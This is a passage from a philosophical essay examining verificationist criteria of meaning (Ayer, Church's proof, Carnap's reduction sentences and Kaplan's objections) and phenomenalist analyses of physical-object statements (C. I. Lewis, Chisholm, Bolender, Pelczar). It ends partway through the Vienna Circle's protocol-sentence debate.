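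Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that such replies "give up the spirit" of structural realism. He returns to one of the usual motives for the view, the argument that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. This is close to Russell's reason for believing that events went on inside the unwatched dictaphone. A relation that someone assembles afterwards, by listing whichever pairs fit the theory, explains nothing about the recording. The explanation needs a relation that connects the conversation with the later sounds. Anyone who accepts Russell's reason for believing in unperceived events therefore already believes that some of them cause others, which is more than a claim about structure.

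## Verifiability as a criterion of meaning

Russell took it for granted that two theories could agree about every percept and still disagree about unperceived events. Members of the Vienna Circle denied this. They held that a statement has factual meaning only if experience could show whether it is true, so theories that differ in no possible experience do not really disagree. This provides a short argument for phenomenalism:

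1. The meaning of a statement is whatever would verify it.
2. Only experience can verify a statement about the world.
3. So the meaning of a statement about a table is something about experience.

The argument derived from Hume relies on the doubtful premise that nobody can infer unobserved causes. The verifiability argument avoids this premise by implying that statements about tables were never about unobserved causes.

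A. J. Ayer, who had spent some time in Vienna, brought the criterion to English readers in 1936 with *Language, Truth and Logic*. In it he imagines experts who have to decide whether Goya painted a certain picture. They can compare it with his known works. But if one thinks the picture is objectively real and another thinks it is a set of ideas in somebody's mind, no examination of it will settle the matter. Ayer concluded that realists and idealists have nothing to argue about here. His own phenomenalism was the claim about meaning, not Berkeley's claim about what exists.

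Step 1 seems to confuse meaning with evidence. Blood on a man's coat may help to verify that he committed a murder, but "he committed a murder" is not about blood on a coat. Ayer agreed in the introduction to his second edition (1946), where he said that only some of the observations relevant to a statement belong to its meaning. He still thought that its meaning included nothing besides observations. He could reply that somebody might have watched the murder, whereas nobody can check on a table except by having experiences. But that shows only that experience is our sole evidence for tables, which a realist accepts.

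Whatever its merits, this argument needs a criterion for which statements experience can verify, and verificationists found one surprisingly hard to formulate.

### Proof, refutation and relevance

The criterion does not apply to *analytic* statements, which are true simply because of what their words mean. It requires other statements only to be verifiable in principle. In 1936 nobody could check whether there were mountains on the far side of the moon, but people knew what sort of observation would settle it. Ayer contrasted this with a sentence picked at random from the idealist F. H. Bradley, that the Absolute "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress".

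According to the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*, Friedrich Waismann was the first to formulate the principle explicitly, in 1930. He and Moritz Schlick held that a statement is meaningful only if observations could prove it conclusively. This excludes the laws of nature, because a law such as "arsenic is poisonous" covers endlessly many cases, and nobody can examine them all. Schlick accepted this and held that laws were an important kind of nonsense, which Ayer thought was merely a hedge. One might instead regard a law as a rule for inferring one observation from another, but Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, points out that it is then hard to make sense of denying a law, or of saying that one of two laws holds.

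Karl Popper had proposed that scientific statements are those that observations could refute. He wanted to separate science from other subjects, not sense from nonsense, but Ayer considered the proposal as a criterion of meaning. Laws pass this test, but claims that something exists fail it, since nobody can search everywhere. A third kind of statement fails both tests:

| Statement | Could observations prove it? | Could observations refute it? |
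|---|---|---|
| All arsenic is poisonous | No | Yes |
| Some arsenic is harmless | Yes | No |
| Every substance has a solvent | No | No |

The first two statements contradict each other, so under either test alone, a statement could be meaningful while its denial was meaningless. Accepting statements that pass at least one test avoids this problem but still excludes the third statement, because refuting it would require a substance that had resisted every possible solvent. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame (2011) list statements with "most" as another difficulty. Ayer also denied that observations ever refute a hypothesis conclusively, because we can always suppose that the circumstances were not as they seemed.

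He therefore asked only that some observation be relevant. A statement *S* has factual meaning if, together with certain other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. (An observation statement records an actual or possible observation, though verificationists disagreed about what such a record describes.)

This criterion excludes practically nothing, as Isaiah Berlin pointed out. "The Absolute is lazy" (*S*) and "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is white" together entail "this is white" (*O*). The conditional alone does not entail *O*, because it would also be true if the Absolute were industrious and this were black. So "the Absolute is lazy" has factual meaning under this criterion. Kaplan notes in *Significance and Analyticity* that the same argument works for any non-analytic statement *S*, as long as we choose an *O* that does not follow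 from the denial of *S*.

### Church's proof

Berlin's trick uses an additional premise that is as suspect as *S* itself. In 1946 Ayer tried to exclude such premises by means of two definitions:

- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with one or more observation statements it entails another that they do not entail without it.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if together with certain other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that they do not entail without it. Each of these premises must be analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

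A statement that is not analytic must be verifiable in one of these ways. "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" therefore cannot be a premise. Ayer allowed analytic premises to accommodate physics, where a "dictionary" can connect words for unobservable things with observations.

The American logician Alonzo Church refuted the new version in a review of 1949. Let *O*<sub>1</sub>, *O*<sub>2</sub> and *O*<sub>3</sub> be observation statements, none of which entails any of the others, such as "the bell is ringing", "the cup is white" and "the room smells of coffee". Let *S* be any statement whatever, and let *D* be

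(not-*O*<sub>1</sub> and *O*<sub>2</sub>) or (*O*<sub>3</sub> and not-*S*).

1. *D* together with *O*<sub>1</sub> entails *O*<sub>3</sub>, because *O*<sub>1</sub> rules out the first half of *D*. *O*<sub>1</sub> alone does not entail *O*<sub>3</sub>, so *D* is directly verifiable.
2. *S* together with *D* entails *O*<sub>2</sub>, because *S* rules out the second half of *D*.
3. If *D* alone does not entail *O*<sub>2</sub>, then *S* is indirectly verifiable.
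4. If *D* alone does entail *O*<sub>2</sub>, then so does its second half, "*O*<sub>3</sub> and not-*S*". *O*<sub>3</sub> does not entail *O*<sub>2</sub> without help, so not-*S* is directly verifiable.
5. So either *S* or its denial is verifiable.

Step 3 applies when *S* is "the Absolute is lazy", because the sentence about coffee and "the Absolute is not lazy" do not together entail that the cup is white. So "the Absolute is lazy" has factual meaning by Ayer's criterion.

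The proof works because the observation statements in *D* let it qualify even though it also contains *S*. Carl Hempel noticed a simpler case of the same fault. "The cup is white and the Absolute is lazy" entails everything that "the cup is white" entails, so it passes too. The natural remedy is to require that every part of a meaningful statement be meaningful, but then we need a test for the parts, and eventually for single words.

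### Why "soluble" resists definition

Carnap had been looking for a test of whether a word has meaning since the 1930s. If philosophers could define every scientific term by observable properties, a word without such a definition would be meaningless. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) gave up the hope of defining every term this way, along with the demand for conclusive verification. Even "there is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies endlessly many predictions, so we can only confirm it more and more.

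The words that resisted definition were *disposition terms*, which describe how a thing reacts under certain conditions. Suppose we define "soluble" as follows, where *W*(*x*, *t*) means that *x* is in water at time *t* and *D*(*x*, *t*) that *x* dissolves at *t*:

*x* is soluble if and only if, for every *t*, if *W*(*x*, *t*) then *D*(*x*, *t*).

In the logic Carnap used, "if *p* then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. He considers a wooden match that was never in water before he burnt it up yesterday. *W* is false of the match at every time, so the conditional is always true and the match counts as soluble, although wood does not dissolve.

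Carnap's solution was to put the test condition first, in what he called a *reduction sentence*:

For every *x* and *t*, if *W*(*x*, *t*), then *x* is soluble if and only if *D*(*x*, *t*).

| Object | Behaviour | Verdict of the definition | Verdict of the reduction sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar lump | Dissolves in water | Soluble | Soluble |
| Pebble | Stays whole in water | Not soluble | Not soluble |
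| Burnt match | Never in water | Soluble | None |

Further reduction sentences can settle more cases. For instance, we might add that objects of the same substance are alike in solubility, and then test another piece of wood. But as long as some cases remain open, "soluble" has only a partial definition, and we cannot always replace it with observational words. Carnap thereby gave up the kind of definition that the *Aufbau* had promised. Besides giving part of the word's meaning, his reduction sentence implies a claim about the world, that nothing dissolves in water on one occasion and stays whole in water on another.

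A more natural definition is that a thing is soluble if it *would* dissolve in water. The match correctly fails this test. But nobody can now observe what the match would have done, so an empiricist who accepts this definition must explain how people verify claims about what would have happened. Mill's possibilities of sensation also depend on such claims.

### Carnap's criterion for theoretical terms

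By 1956 Carnap no longer asked for even a partial definition of each term. He thought that words such as "electron" get their meaning from a theory *T* together with postulates *C* that connect some of its terms with observation. Kaplan restates his criterion. A theoretical term *m* is significant relative to a class *K* of other theoretical terms if there are sentences *S<sub>M</sub>*, *S<sub>K</sub>* and *S<sub>O</sub>* such that:

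- *S<sub>M</sub>* contains *m* and no other non-logical term, *S<sub>K</sub>* contains only terms from *K*, and *S<sub>O</sub>* is an observation sentence.
- *S<sub>M</sub>*, *S<sub>K</sub>*, *T* and *C* are consistent and together entail *S<sub>O</sub>*.
- *S<sub>K</sub>*, *T* and *C* do not entail *S<sub>O</sub>* without *S<sub>M</sub>*.

In other words, *m* must make a difference to what we can predict. The first terms must qualify with *K* empty, and later ones can use those that have already qualified. A sentence is significant if all its theoretical terms are. Berlin's and Church's tricks fail here, because *S<sub>M</sub>* cannot mix *m* with observational words and the theory is fixed in advance.

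In one small theory, charged things move a needle, magnetic things attract iron filings, and things are blessed if and only if they are hallowed. "Charged" qualifies as meaningful because "everything is charged" implies that everything moves a needle. "Magnetic" qualifies likewise. "Blessed" and "hallowed" are connected only with each other, so they do not qualify, which seems right.

Kaplan's first objection is that mere definitions can change this. Let us add two new terms:

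- *x* is *d*<sub>1</sub> if and only if *x* is blessed and something is charged.
- *x* is *d*<sub>2</sub> if and only if, if *x* is blessed, then something is magnetic.

| Term | *S<sub>M</sub>* | *S<sub>K</sub>* | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d*<sub>1</sub> | Everything is *d*<sub>1</sub> | None needed | Something moves a needle |
| *d*<sub>2</sub> | Everything is *d*<sub>2</sub> | Something is *d*<sub>1</sub> | Something attracts filings |
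| Blessed | Everything is blessed | Something is *d*<sub>2</sub> | Something attracts filings |

Each term qualifies with the help of the one before it, so "blessed" becomes significant although the theory gains no empirical content. Kaplan admits that Carnap had restricted his criterion to undefined terms. But we could list the same two sentences as postulates instead of definitions, and they would still add no empirical content on an account of analytic truth that Carnap proposed in 1958.

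The second objection is that the criterion can also exclude too much. If we replace "magnetic" throughout the theory with "magnetic<sub>1</sub> and magnetic<sub>2</sub>", all the old predictions about observable things still follow. But "everything is magnetic<sub>1</sub>" predicts nothing until we add that something is magnetic<sub>2</sub>, and vice versa, so neither term can qualify as significant before the other. Kaplan splits three of the six terms in an example theory, sometimes with "or" instead of "and". The resulting theory makes the same predictions but has no significant terms.

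I find the second objection more damaging, because real theories are often like this. In Newton's mechanics, we cannot predict how a body will move from its mass alone, because we also need to know what forces act on it. Testing terms in groups might help, and Leitgeb mentions a defence of Carnap that Richard Creath published in 1976. When Kaplan presented his objections at a meeting in 1959, Carnap was already trying a different approach.

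### Does the criterion pass its own test?

Critics also applied the criterion to itself. "Every meaningful statement is either analytic or verifiable" does not look analytic, since people who call Bradley's sentence meaningful are not misusing an English word. If it is an empirical claim about which sentences people find meaningful, Bradley's readers are evidence against it. So the criterion seems to be either false or, by its own standard, meaningless.

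Ayer replied that he intended the verification principle as a definition, though not an arbitrary one. He conceded that "meaning" has other senses, but claimed that a statement that failed his test could not be understood in the way people understand scientific hypotheses and everyday remarks.

Carnap (1937), in *Testability and Meaning--Continued*, separated two questions. Whether a sentence of an existing language meets some standard of confirmability has a true or false answer. Which sentences a new scientific language should contain is a practical question, answered by a proposal. His example is "This stone is now thinking about Vienna," which the Vienna Circle used to call meaningless. Carnap now preferred a language that includes the sentence and counts it as false. He thought the Circle had stated a decision as though it were a fact, not that its earlier view had been wrong.

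This answers the charge, because a proposal is neither true nor false and does not need verifying. But people can reject a proposal, and Ayer came to doubt that any metaphysician would accept the criterion. The answer also undermines the argument for phenomenalism, because a proposal about how scientists should talk cannot establish that statements about tables are already about experience. Carnap himself thought that a scientific language could take "this thing is brown" as basic and leave out sentences about perceptions.

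### Weaker criteria

Hempel's *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* (1950) reviewed the attempts to state the criterion, and he returned to the subject a year later. He concluded that philosophers should stop looking for a test that single sentences pass or fail, because a sentence has consequences for experience only in combination with others. They can instead judge a whole theory by how clear it is, how much it predicts, how simple it is and how well the evidence supports it, all of which are matters of degree. On this view, a theory is worse if it includes a sentence about the Absolute that adds no predictions, but there is no sharp line beyond which the theory becomes meaningless. *Minimal Verificationism* (2015) reports that most philosophers had abandoned the project by the early 1960s, but defends a version of it.

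Leitgeb defends another, using probabilities. On his account, a sentence *A* is meaningful for a community if learning *A* would change the probability that some reasonable member gives to some sentence *B* that the community already understands. Where *A* and *B* both have positive probability, *P*(*B* | *A*) is greater than *P*(*B*) exactly when

*P*(*A* and *B*) > *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*).

This condition is symmetric in *A* and *B*, so it holds exactly when *P*(*A* | *B*) is greater than *P*(*A*), and the same is true with "less than". So *A* is meaningful in this sense if and only if some such *B* would confirm or disconfirm it, which is a verifiability criterion.

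Whether a sentence meets the criterion depends on what people already believe. Bradley's sentence may be meaningless for the Vienna Circle, but it would have been meaningful for any Oxford idealists who thought it likely that certain observable things would happen if it was true. This is Berlin's "if *S* then *O*" again, but as something a person might believe. Leitgeb accepts this dependence on belief, and says that the criterion alone is not enough to condemn metaphysics. It concerns only whether asserting a sentence would affect what people expect, and a sentence that fails it may still be true. He quotes Elliott Sober's example "undetectable angels exist", which Sober considers untestable but not gibberish. Sober seems right, since we have to understand the sentence to tell that no test would bear on it.

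There is probably still a useful notion of empirical significance. Lutz (2012), in *Criteria of Empirical Significance*, found that many of the criteria philosophers have suggested are equivalent or closely related, although they started from different ideas. Lutz (2017), in *Carnap on empirical significance*, dismisses Carnap's tests for terms as almost trivial but defends his tests for whole sentences. Metaphysical sentences are analytic rather than meaningless under the most successful of these sentence tests.

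*Verificationism Revisited* proposes to count simplicity as a kind of support. If everything in the universe had shrunk overnight in the same proportion, rulers would have shrunk too and no measurement would reveal it. But it is simpler to suppose that this did not happen, and on this proposal that gives us reason to believe it. Counting simplicity makes the criterion more plausible and removes its support for phenomenalism. It is also simpler to suppose that Russell's dictaphone stayed in the room during the conversation than that it vanished and came back, so a verificationist who counts simplicity can accept the realist's claim as both meaningful and well supported.

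## Translating statements about objects into conditionals about sensation

Verificationists had a reason to think that statements about tables are really about experience, but they still had to say which experiences. Carnap's answer was to assign colours to points of space. A. J. Ayer, in *The Foundations of Empirical Knowledge* (1940), and C. I. Lewis, in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), instead started from possibilities of sensation, as Mill had. They expressed each possibility as a conditional, which says what a person would experience if she first had certain other experiences. Both accepted that no finite list of conditionals would be enough, so a statement about a table could at best be equivalent to an unlimited set of them. (Lewis was an American logician, and not related to David Lewis.)

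### Lewis's doorknob

Suppose that a woman says there is a doorknob in front of her. According to Lewis, her statement entails that if she seemed to see a doorknob, and seemed to reach out and grasp it, then in all probability she would seem to feel something hard and round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* gives the general form as

(*S* and *A*) → (*h*)*E*,

where *S* is an appearance, *A* is the experience of doing something, *E* is the experience that follows, and (*h*) means "in all probability". The word "seem" is there to keep physical things out of the translation. Reaching is a movement of the body, but a person asleep in bed can have the experience of reaching.

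Lewis's arrow is stronger than the material "if", under which Carnap's burnt match counted as soluble. Lewis said it stands for a "real connection", a regularity that people learn from experience and that also covers what would happen in cases that never arise. So the conditional can be true of a doorknob nobody is looking at. Lewis thought this separated his view from idealism.

He added "in all probability" because failing to feel the knob once does not prove that there is no knob. The same statement entails indefinitely many other conditionals. If a sheet of paper is in front of someone and she seems to move her eyes, she will probably seem to see it shift. If she seems to pick it up and tear it, she will probably seem to see or feel torn paper.

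Successful tests therefore support a statement about an object without ever proving it. Suppose that the woman thinks it as likely as not that the doorknob is merely painted on the door. If it is real, grasping at it will give her the hard, round feeling 95 times in 100, and if it is painted, only once in 100. After one success, the probability that it is real is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

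A second success, if independent of the first, raises this to about 0.9999. Most of the gain comes from the first test, and no number of tests raises the probability to 1, which is how Lewis thought knowledge of objects works.

In 1929 Lewis let the "if" clause mention physical conditions, such as the state of the light or of the observer's body. By 1946 he held that *S* must include only how such conditions appear. *S* might then cover a look of daylight or a feeling of being clear-headed, along with the look of the doorknob.

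### Chisholm's argument

In 1948 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued that a statement *P* about a physical object does not entail any conditional *R* about experience, however long *R* is.

1. If *P* entails *R*, then *P* together with any further statement *Q* also entails *R*.
2. For every *R*, there is a *Q* about the observer or the conditions of observation such that *P* and *Q* could both be true while *R* was false.
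3. So *P* does not entail *R*.
4. If *P* meant the same as a set of conditionals about experience, it would entail each of them.
5. So *P* does not mean the same as any such set.

Step 1 follows from the definition of entailment. If there is no possible case in which *P* is true and *R* is false, there is none in which *P* and *Q* are both true and *R* is false. Making the set of conditionals infinite does not help, because of step 4.

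Examples support step 2. A woman whose fingertips are permanently anaesthetised can touch a doorknob and feel nothing hard or round. *Factual Phenomenalism* (Bolender 1998) describes a paralysed person who hallucinates moving his hand, and a red book that does not look red under a strong blue light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table that drops through a trap door just before anyone would see it and comes back up after that person leaves.

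Lewis could add further appearances to the "if" clause, such as that the woman's fingers feel normal. But fingertips can be numb without feeling numb. For any *S* and *A* that do not logically include *E*, *Q* can be the statement that the observer's brain is attached to a device that blocks *E* whenever *S* and *A* occur. This seems possible for any list of appearances, and it has nothing to do with whether the doorknob is there. A phenomenalist who denied that *P* and *Q* could both be true would have to say that attaching the device removes the doorknob.

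The phenomenalist could also add conditions to the statement being translated. Perhaps "there is a doorknob in front of me, and I am neither paralysed nor hallucinating" entails the conditional, even if "there is a doorknob in front of me" does not. Bolender points out that the phenomenalist must then translate "I am not paralysed" as well. This physical statement will entail conditionals about experience only if we add more physical conditions, which also need translating.

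### Does probability rescue the translation?

Lewis replied the same year in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). He said that Chisholm had overlooked the words "in all probability", and that step 1 fails when *R* is a statement of probability.

Suppose that nine lamps in ten give ordinary light and the tenth gives blue light, under which red things look black. If a red book lies under a lamp chosen at random, the probability that it looks red is

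0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

If we learn that the lamp is blue, the probability falls to 0. The two probabilities don't conflict, because they are based on different information. So Lewis is right that one blue lamp, or one numb hand, does not refute a claim about what is probable.

But the figure of 0.9 came from a fact about lamps. In a theatre where nine lamps in ten are blue, the same book would be just as red but would look red with a probability of only 0.1. Chisholm can therefore let *Q* be "nine lamps in ten are blue". The book is then red, but it is false that it would probably look red. Step 1 applies after all, because a claim that something is probable is itself true or false, and if "the book is red" entails that claim, the claim must be true whenever the book is red.

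Lewis could say that *E* is probable given *S*, *A* and the fact that the book is red. But that statement mentions the book, so it cannot help explain in terms of experience what it is for the book to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if such a statement is true by logic alone, every statement entails it, so it cannot be part of the factual content of "the book is red".

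Lewis held that a probability is always relative to a body of data, which ultimately consists of what a person now experiences and seems to remember. This handles some of the cases better than treating probabilities as frequencies, which he rejected. If the woman's fingertips went numb an hour ago and she has not noticed, her memories still support the prediction that she will feel something hard, so the conditional is true although the prediction fails. If her fingers tingle, the prediction that she will feel nothing hard belongs to a different conditional, with tingling in its "if" clause, and both conditionals can be true.

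The difficult case is a woman whose fingertips have always been numb but have never felt odd to her. Given her memories, a hard, round feeling is unlikely even when there is a doorknob in front of her. In 1950, Roderick Firth suggested that the expectation of a hard, round feeling is part of the thought the rest of us express with the word "doorknob". On this view, our thought entails the same things regardless of what someone with a different history would expect.

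This saves the entailment but creates two serious problems. First, if expectations of this kind make up the thought, then the numb woman has a different thought when she uses the same words, so she and a friend who both say that there is a doorknob on the door do not quite agree. Second, our own thought is also true of her situation, and if the conditional is true there too, that can only be because *our* memories support it. Then "there is a doorknob" entails something about what somebody remembers, yet there could be a doorknob in front of people who had never touched anything like one. So the word "probably" does not save the translation on either account of probability, because the presence of a doorknob determines neither the frequencies, which depend on lamps and fingers, nor the support, which depends on memories.

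Lewis saw how much was at stake. He wrote that if Chisholm was right, the type of empiricism he defended would be "altogether indefensible", and he expected scepticism to follow. Chisholm drew a milder conclusion. He thought that someone who spontaneously believes she sees a doorknob has some justification just because she believes it, much as Lewis had said about memory. (Quine concluded that only groups of statements have consequences for experience.)

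### Places, times and laws

A translation must also say *where* the doorknob is without naming any physical place. Phenomenalists relied on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a sensory route, the series of overlapping sense data that a person would have on the way there. But the route depends on where the person starts, which the phenomenalist has to specify by an earlier route, and so on. People also understand statements about places without knowing a sensory route to them. Most of us know what it means to say that there are penguins at the South Pole, but could not say which series of sensations would guarantee that we had arrived there. It is even less clear which sensations would have had to be available, and to whom, for it to be true that a pine tree stood on the site of someone's house in 1000 BC.

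Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, raised a deeper problem in 1963. Most of the conditionals in a translation describe experiences that nobody has had. We can have reason to believe them only if we can discover regularities among sense data and extend them to new cases. Lewis agreed, and said that all empirical knowledge ultimately rests on "primitive generalizations" about direct experience. But the regularities that people actually know involve physical conditions. In ordinary light, someone with normal eyes who looks away from a table and back again will see the same brown patch if nobody has moved the table. If we leave out these conditions, the generalization often fails because the patch doesn't reappear.

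Some regularities hold within one person's experience. Whenever a certain man has the visual experience of his front door and then the feeling of pushing it, he soon has the visual experience of a green carpet. This holds because he lives there and bought a green carpet for the hall, so it is no guide to what a visitor to another house would see. Lewis's conditionals were supposed to describe what *anyone* would experience. It is hard to see how a person could judge that her own past experience is a good guide to other people's without relying on beliefs about how objects affect human bodies in general.

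This does not prove that sense data have no order of their own. Carnap tried to find one by choosing the assignment of colours that involved the least change, using all of a person's experience at once rather than one sequence at a time. But phenomenalism needs such an order, and Sellars was right that nobody had shown that one exists.

### What makes the conditionals true?

Isaiah Berlin objected in *Empirical Propositions and Hypothetical Statements* (1950) that conditionals are the wrong kind of statement for translating claims about objects. "There is a table in the study" describes what is in the study now, whereas its translation describes only what would happen if something else happened.

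Suppose two studies are unoccupied, so that nobody is having any experience in either, and only the first contains a table. For the phenomenalist, the only difference between them is that certain conditionals about sensation are true of the first and false of the second. Usually something actual explains such a difference. For example, one white cube would dissolve in water and another would not, because the first is made of sugar and the second of chalk. A realist can point to the table, as with Mill's empty room. Lewis can say that a real connection holds in one study and not in the other, but this seems to restate the difference rather than explain it.

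The unlimited length of the list is a less serious problem than it looks, because people can understand an infinite list if they have a rule for producing it, as they do with the even numbers. But the only rule anyone has for listing the conditionals about a table is to include whatever a person would experience if there were a table there. That rule mentions the table, so nobody could learn the meaning of "table" from it.

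### Phenomenalism without translation

Materialists once faced a similar difficulty. They had hoped to find a necessary and sufficient physical condition for each kind of mental state. In the late 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that creatures with very different bodies might all feel pain, so no single physical condition was necessary for it. Many materialists gave up the search and claimed only that the mental facts supervene on the physical ones. Bolender proposes that phenomenalists likewise claim only that the physical facts supervene on the mental ones.

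He calls the set of all truths about experience in a possible world its sensory Book, and the set of all its physical truths its physical Book. The sensory Book includes truths about what people would experience. His first version of the theory is that any two worlds with the same sensory Book have the same physical Book.

Such dependence does not require translation, as with David Lewis's picture made of dots. Bolender uses the philosopher David Armstrong's example of a nation. A nation is nothing more than people and their relations, yet someone can understand that the United States entered the Second World War without knowing which members of Congress decided what.

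Chisholm's argument does not apply to this theory, because the theory does not require "there is a doorknob" to entail any particular conditional. In the numb woman's world, she would not feel something hard, but her friends would, and she would feel nothing if she watched a needle prick her finger. The whole pattern of conditionals could determine both that the doorknob is there and that her fingers are numb. The theory also needs no complete list of conditionals and no sensory route to the South Pole.

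Bolender thinks that nothing less than the whole sensory Book can fix any physical fact. Ayer had disagreed. He said that if his telephone suddenly looked like a flowerpot, he would conclude that it had turned into one, or that he no longer knew what was there, but not that it had never been a telephone. Bolender replies by imagining a voice that correctly predicts that a crack in the earth will release chicks carrying tiny umbrellas, and that people's heads will turn out to contain hamsters at control panels, and then announces that no physical object has ever existed. Bolender says this should at least make Ayer hesitate about the telephone. Perhaps it should, but a later experience can make a belief doubtful without making it false, so the example does not show that the earlier experiences left the facts open.

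Bolender corrects a flaw in his first version of the theory. Suppose another world's sensory Book differs from ours only in that one colour, on one occasion, looks slightly darker. Because the Books differ, the first version allows that world to contain no physical objects except something like a toothbrush bristle. Bolender therefore requires that the more alike two worlds are in their sensory facts, the more alike they are in their physical facts. He denies the converse, since two worlds might be physically the same even though people in one saw colours differently.

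Bolender also claims that his theory makes belief in physical objects safer. On a view like Locke's, a person infers things that nobody could ever experience directly, whereas on Bolender's she infers only further facts about experience, which people can often confirm by waiting to see what happens. However, most of the sensory Book describes what people would have experienced but did not. If nobody entered the study at noon, waiting will not reveal what a visitor would have seen there. And if Sellars was right that sense data have no discoverable order of their own, there may be no safe inference from one part of the Book to another.

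Pelczar (2019), in *Defending Phenomenalism*, goes further than Bolender and says what physical things are. A gold brick is a potential for experiences as of a gold brick. The potential for dreaming about a gold brick does not count, because a brick's potential has to be for experiences that cohere with the totality of potential experiences, as waking experiences do and dreams do not. He admits that coherence needs a more precise definition. The view appeals to him partly because the potentials could exist without anyone having experiences. He can therefore reduce physical things to something mental and still allow that a world physically like ours might contain no consciousness.

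He answers Chisholm by denying that a potential consists in the truth of a conditional. A wine glass packed in thick foam is fragile even though it would not break if someone dropped it. Similarly, there may be a potential for feeling a doorknob even if a woman with numb fingers would not feel it.

Berlin's complaint is harder to answer. Armstrong generalized it into the doctrine that powers and possibilities must always rest on something that is not itself a mere power or possibility. Pelczar rejects this doctrine because of radioactivity. A radon atom has about a 50 per cent chance of decaying within four days. We can imagine a world in which the chance is 90 per cent but, by an enormous fluke, only about half of the atoms decay in that time. Everything that actually happens there is the same as in our world, but the potentials are different, so what actually happens does not determine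 which potentials there are. Also, as far as physicists know, nothing more basic about the atom explains its chance of decay.

This is a good reply to Armstrong's doctrine, but it does not fully answer Berlin. The potential to decay belongs to an atom, which is there whether it decays or not, but in the empty study there is supposed to be nothing for the potential to belong to. Pelczar accepts this and asks us to think of the world as only experiences and potentials for them. He can at least explain some potentials by others. Silt carried by the Mississippi explains the river's delta, and he takes both the silt and the delta to be potentials for experience. Scientific explanations can therefore stay as they are. This also makes Sellars's objection less pressing for him than for Lewis, since he does not try to state the laws without physical words.

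Pelczar's theory still requires that no two worlds differ physically without differing in their experiences or potentials for experience. One apparent counterexample is a world with no trees, where people have exactly our experiences only because they are brains in vats on a barren planet, connected to a computer. Pelczar answers that this world also contains a potential for experiences as of those brains and that computer, which our world presumably lacks. He gives a similar answer for a world whose water has no molecules. Something in that world must make experiments come out as if the water had molecules, and he argues that this brings potentials for experience that our world lacks.

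He then considers a version in which a law of nature prevents anyone from ever perceiving the vats. He answers that certain experiences would occur there without that law, and that this is still a fact about potential experience. But a potential that the laws of nature never allow to be realised is as far beyond anyone's experience as the hidden vats are, and it is hard to see what a phenomenalist gains by accepting the potential instead of the vats.

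## The dispute over protocol sentences

The Vienna Circle's physicalists had to translate statements about experience into statements about physical things, the reverse of what Ayer and C. I. Lewis attempted. The hardest sentences for them to accommodate were *protocol sentences*, the records of observation against which scientists test everything else. If these describe private experience, a phenomenalist can say that science is tested only against private experience. If they describe public things such as thermometers and pendulums, verification can end with those things, and the argument from verifiability to phenomenalism fails.

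From about 1931 to 1935, members of the Circle disagreed over what form protocol sentences take and whether scientists may ever reject one.

### The argument from publicity

In 1930 Carnap already wanted to express all of science in physical language. But he still thought that protocols describe private experience, because people know their experiences before they know about things, as Ambrus (2024) reports in *Sources of Linguistic Physicalism*. In a paper of 1932, published in English as *The Unity of Science* (1934), Carnap brought protocols into physical language too. He left open whether the experiences they record are of colour patches, whole scenes or ordinary objects, but held that protocols themselves need no verification. His main argument comes to this:

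1. Anyone can test a scientific sentence.
2. To test one, a person deduces a protocol sentence from it, with the help of other premises, and sees whether she can record that protocol.
3. If the protocol described only her private experience, no sentence about public things would entail it, and nobody else could understand it.
4. So a private protocol could not test science.
5. So any protocol that does test science has the same content as some public sentence.

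If a woman records "red now", the corresponding public sentence is "Her body is in a red-seeing state." This is roughly the state that red things normally produce in her when her eyes are turned towards them, and that leads her to say "red" when asked. Carnap counted two sentences as having the same content if each could be deduced from the other. He answered the objection that "red now" also reports how red looks to her by saying that the look is an image that accompanies the sentence and is not part of its content.

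Carnap also had an explanation of privacy. Only the hungry person is directly aware of her hunger, because only she can report it without a chain of causes that passes outside her body. He thought this was trivial, since the same is true of any physical system and the processes inside it.

Step 3 is doubtful. A fever is evidence of an infection, although "she has a fever" and "she has an infection" do not entail each other. Similarly, the woman might treat a private experience of red as evidence of a tomato in front of her because she believes that tomatoes cause such experiences. Carnap could answer that nobody else can test this belief, since only she can inspect the experience. That is a reason to keep the belief out of a public science, but it does not show that "red now" is about her body. To show that, Carnap needed the principle that a sentence has no scientific content beyond what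 anyone can verify, and he soon came to regard such principles as proposals. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that science can use a private report's public counterpart, but cannot use a private report that has none.

Neurath thought that a private language was impossible. He argued that if Robinson Crusoe wants to connect what he recorded yesterday with what he records today, he must use a language that others could share, because yesterday's Crusoe stands in the same relation to today's Crusoe as Crusoe does to Friday. Neurath also imagined a man who has gone blind and lost his memory, and who reads his own old notes with a special apparatus as if someone else had written them.

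But this man has lost his memory of past experiences, which usually gives a person access to them that others lack. Crusoe may remember how yesterday's red looked to him, but Friday cannot. Ambrus argues that Carnap never accepted Neurath's argument because he assumed that people can reliably recognise their own experiences when they recur. Carnap kept private languages out of science without denying that they could exist.

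### Otto and the table

Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, objected to Carnap's claim that protocols need no verification, which reminded him of the old belief in experiences that nobody may question. He took a protocol to be a factual sentence like any other, except that it names the observer and includes a word for perceiving. "Now red circle" is incomplete because it does not say who saw the circle. His example of a complete protocol has one report inside another, roughly as follows:

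Otto's protocol at 3:17: [Otto's thought at 3:16 was: (At 3:15 Otto perceived a table in the room)].

| Part of the sentence | What it claims | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The whole | Otto made this record at 3:17 | Somebody else wrote it |
| Square brackets | Otto had this thought at 3:16 | He thought of a bird, and wrote "table" to amuse himself |
| Round brackets | There was a table, and Otto perceived it | He was hallucinating |

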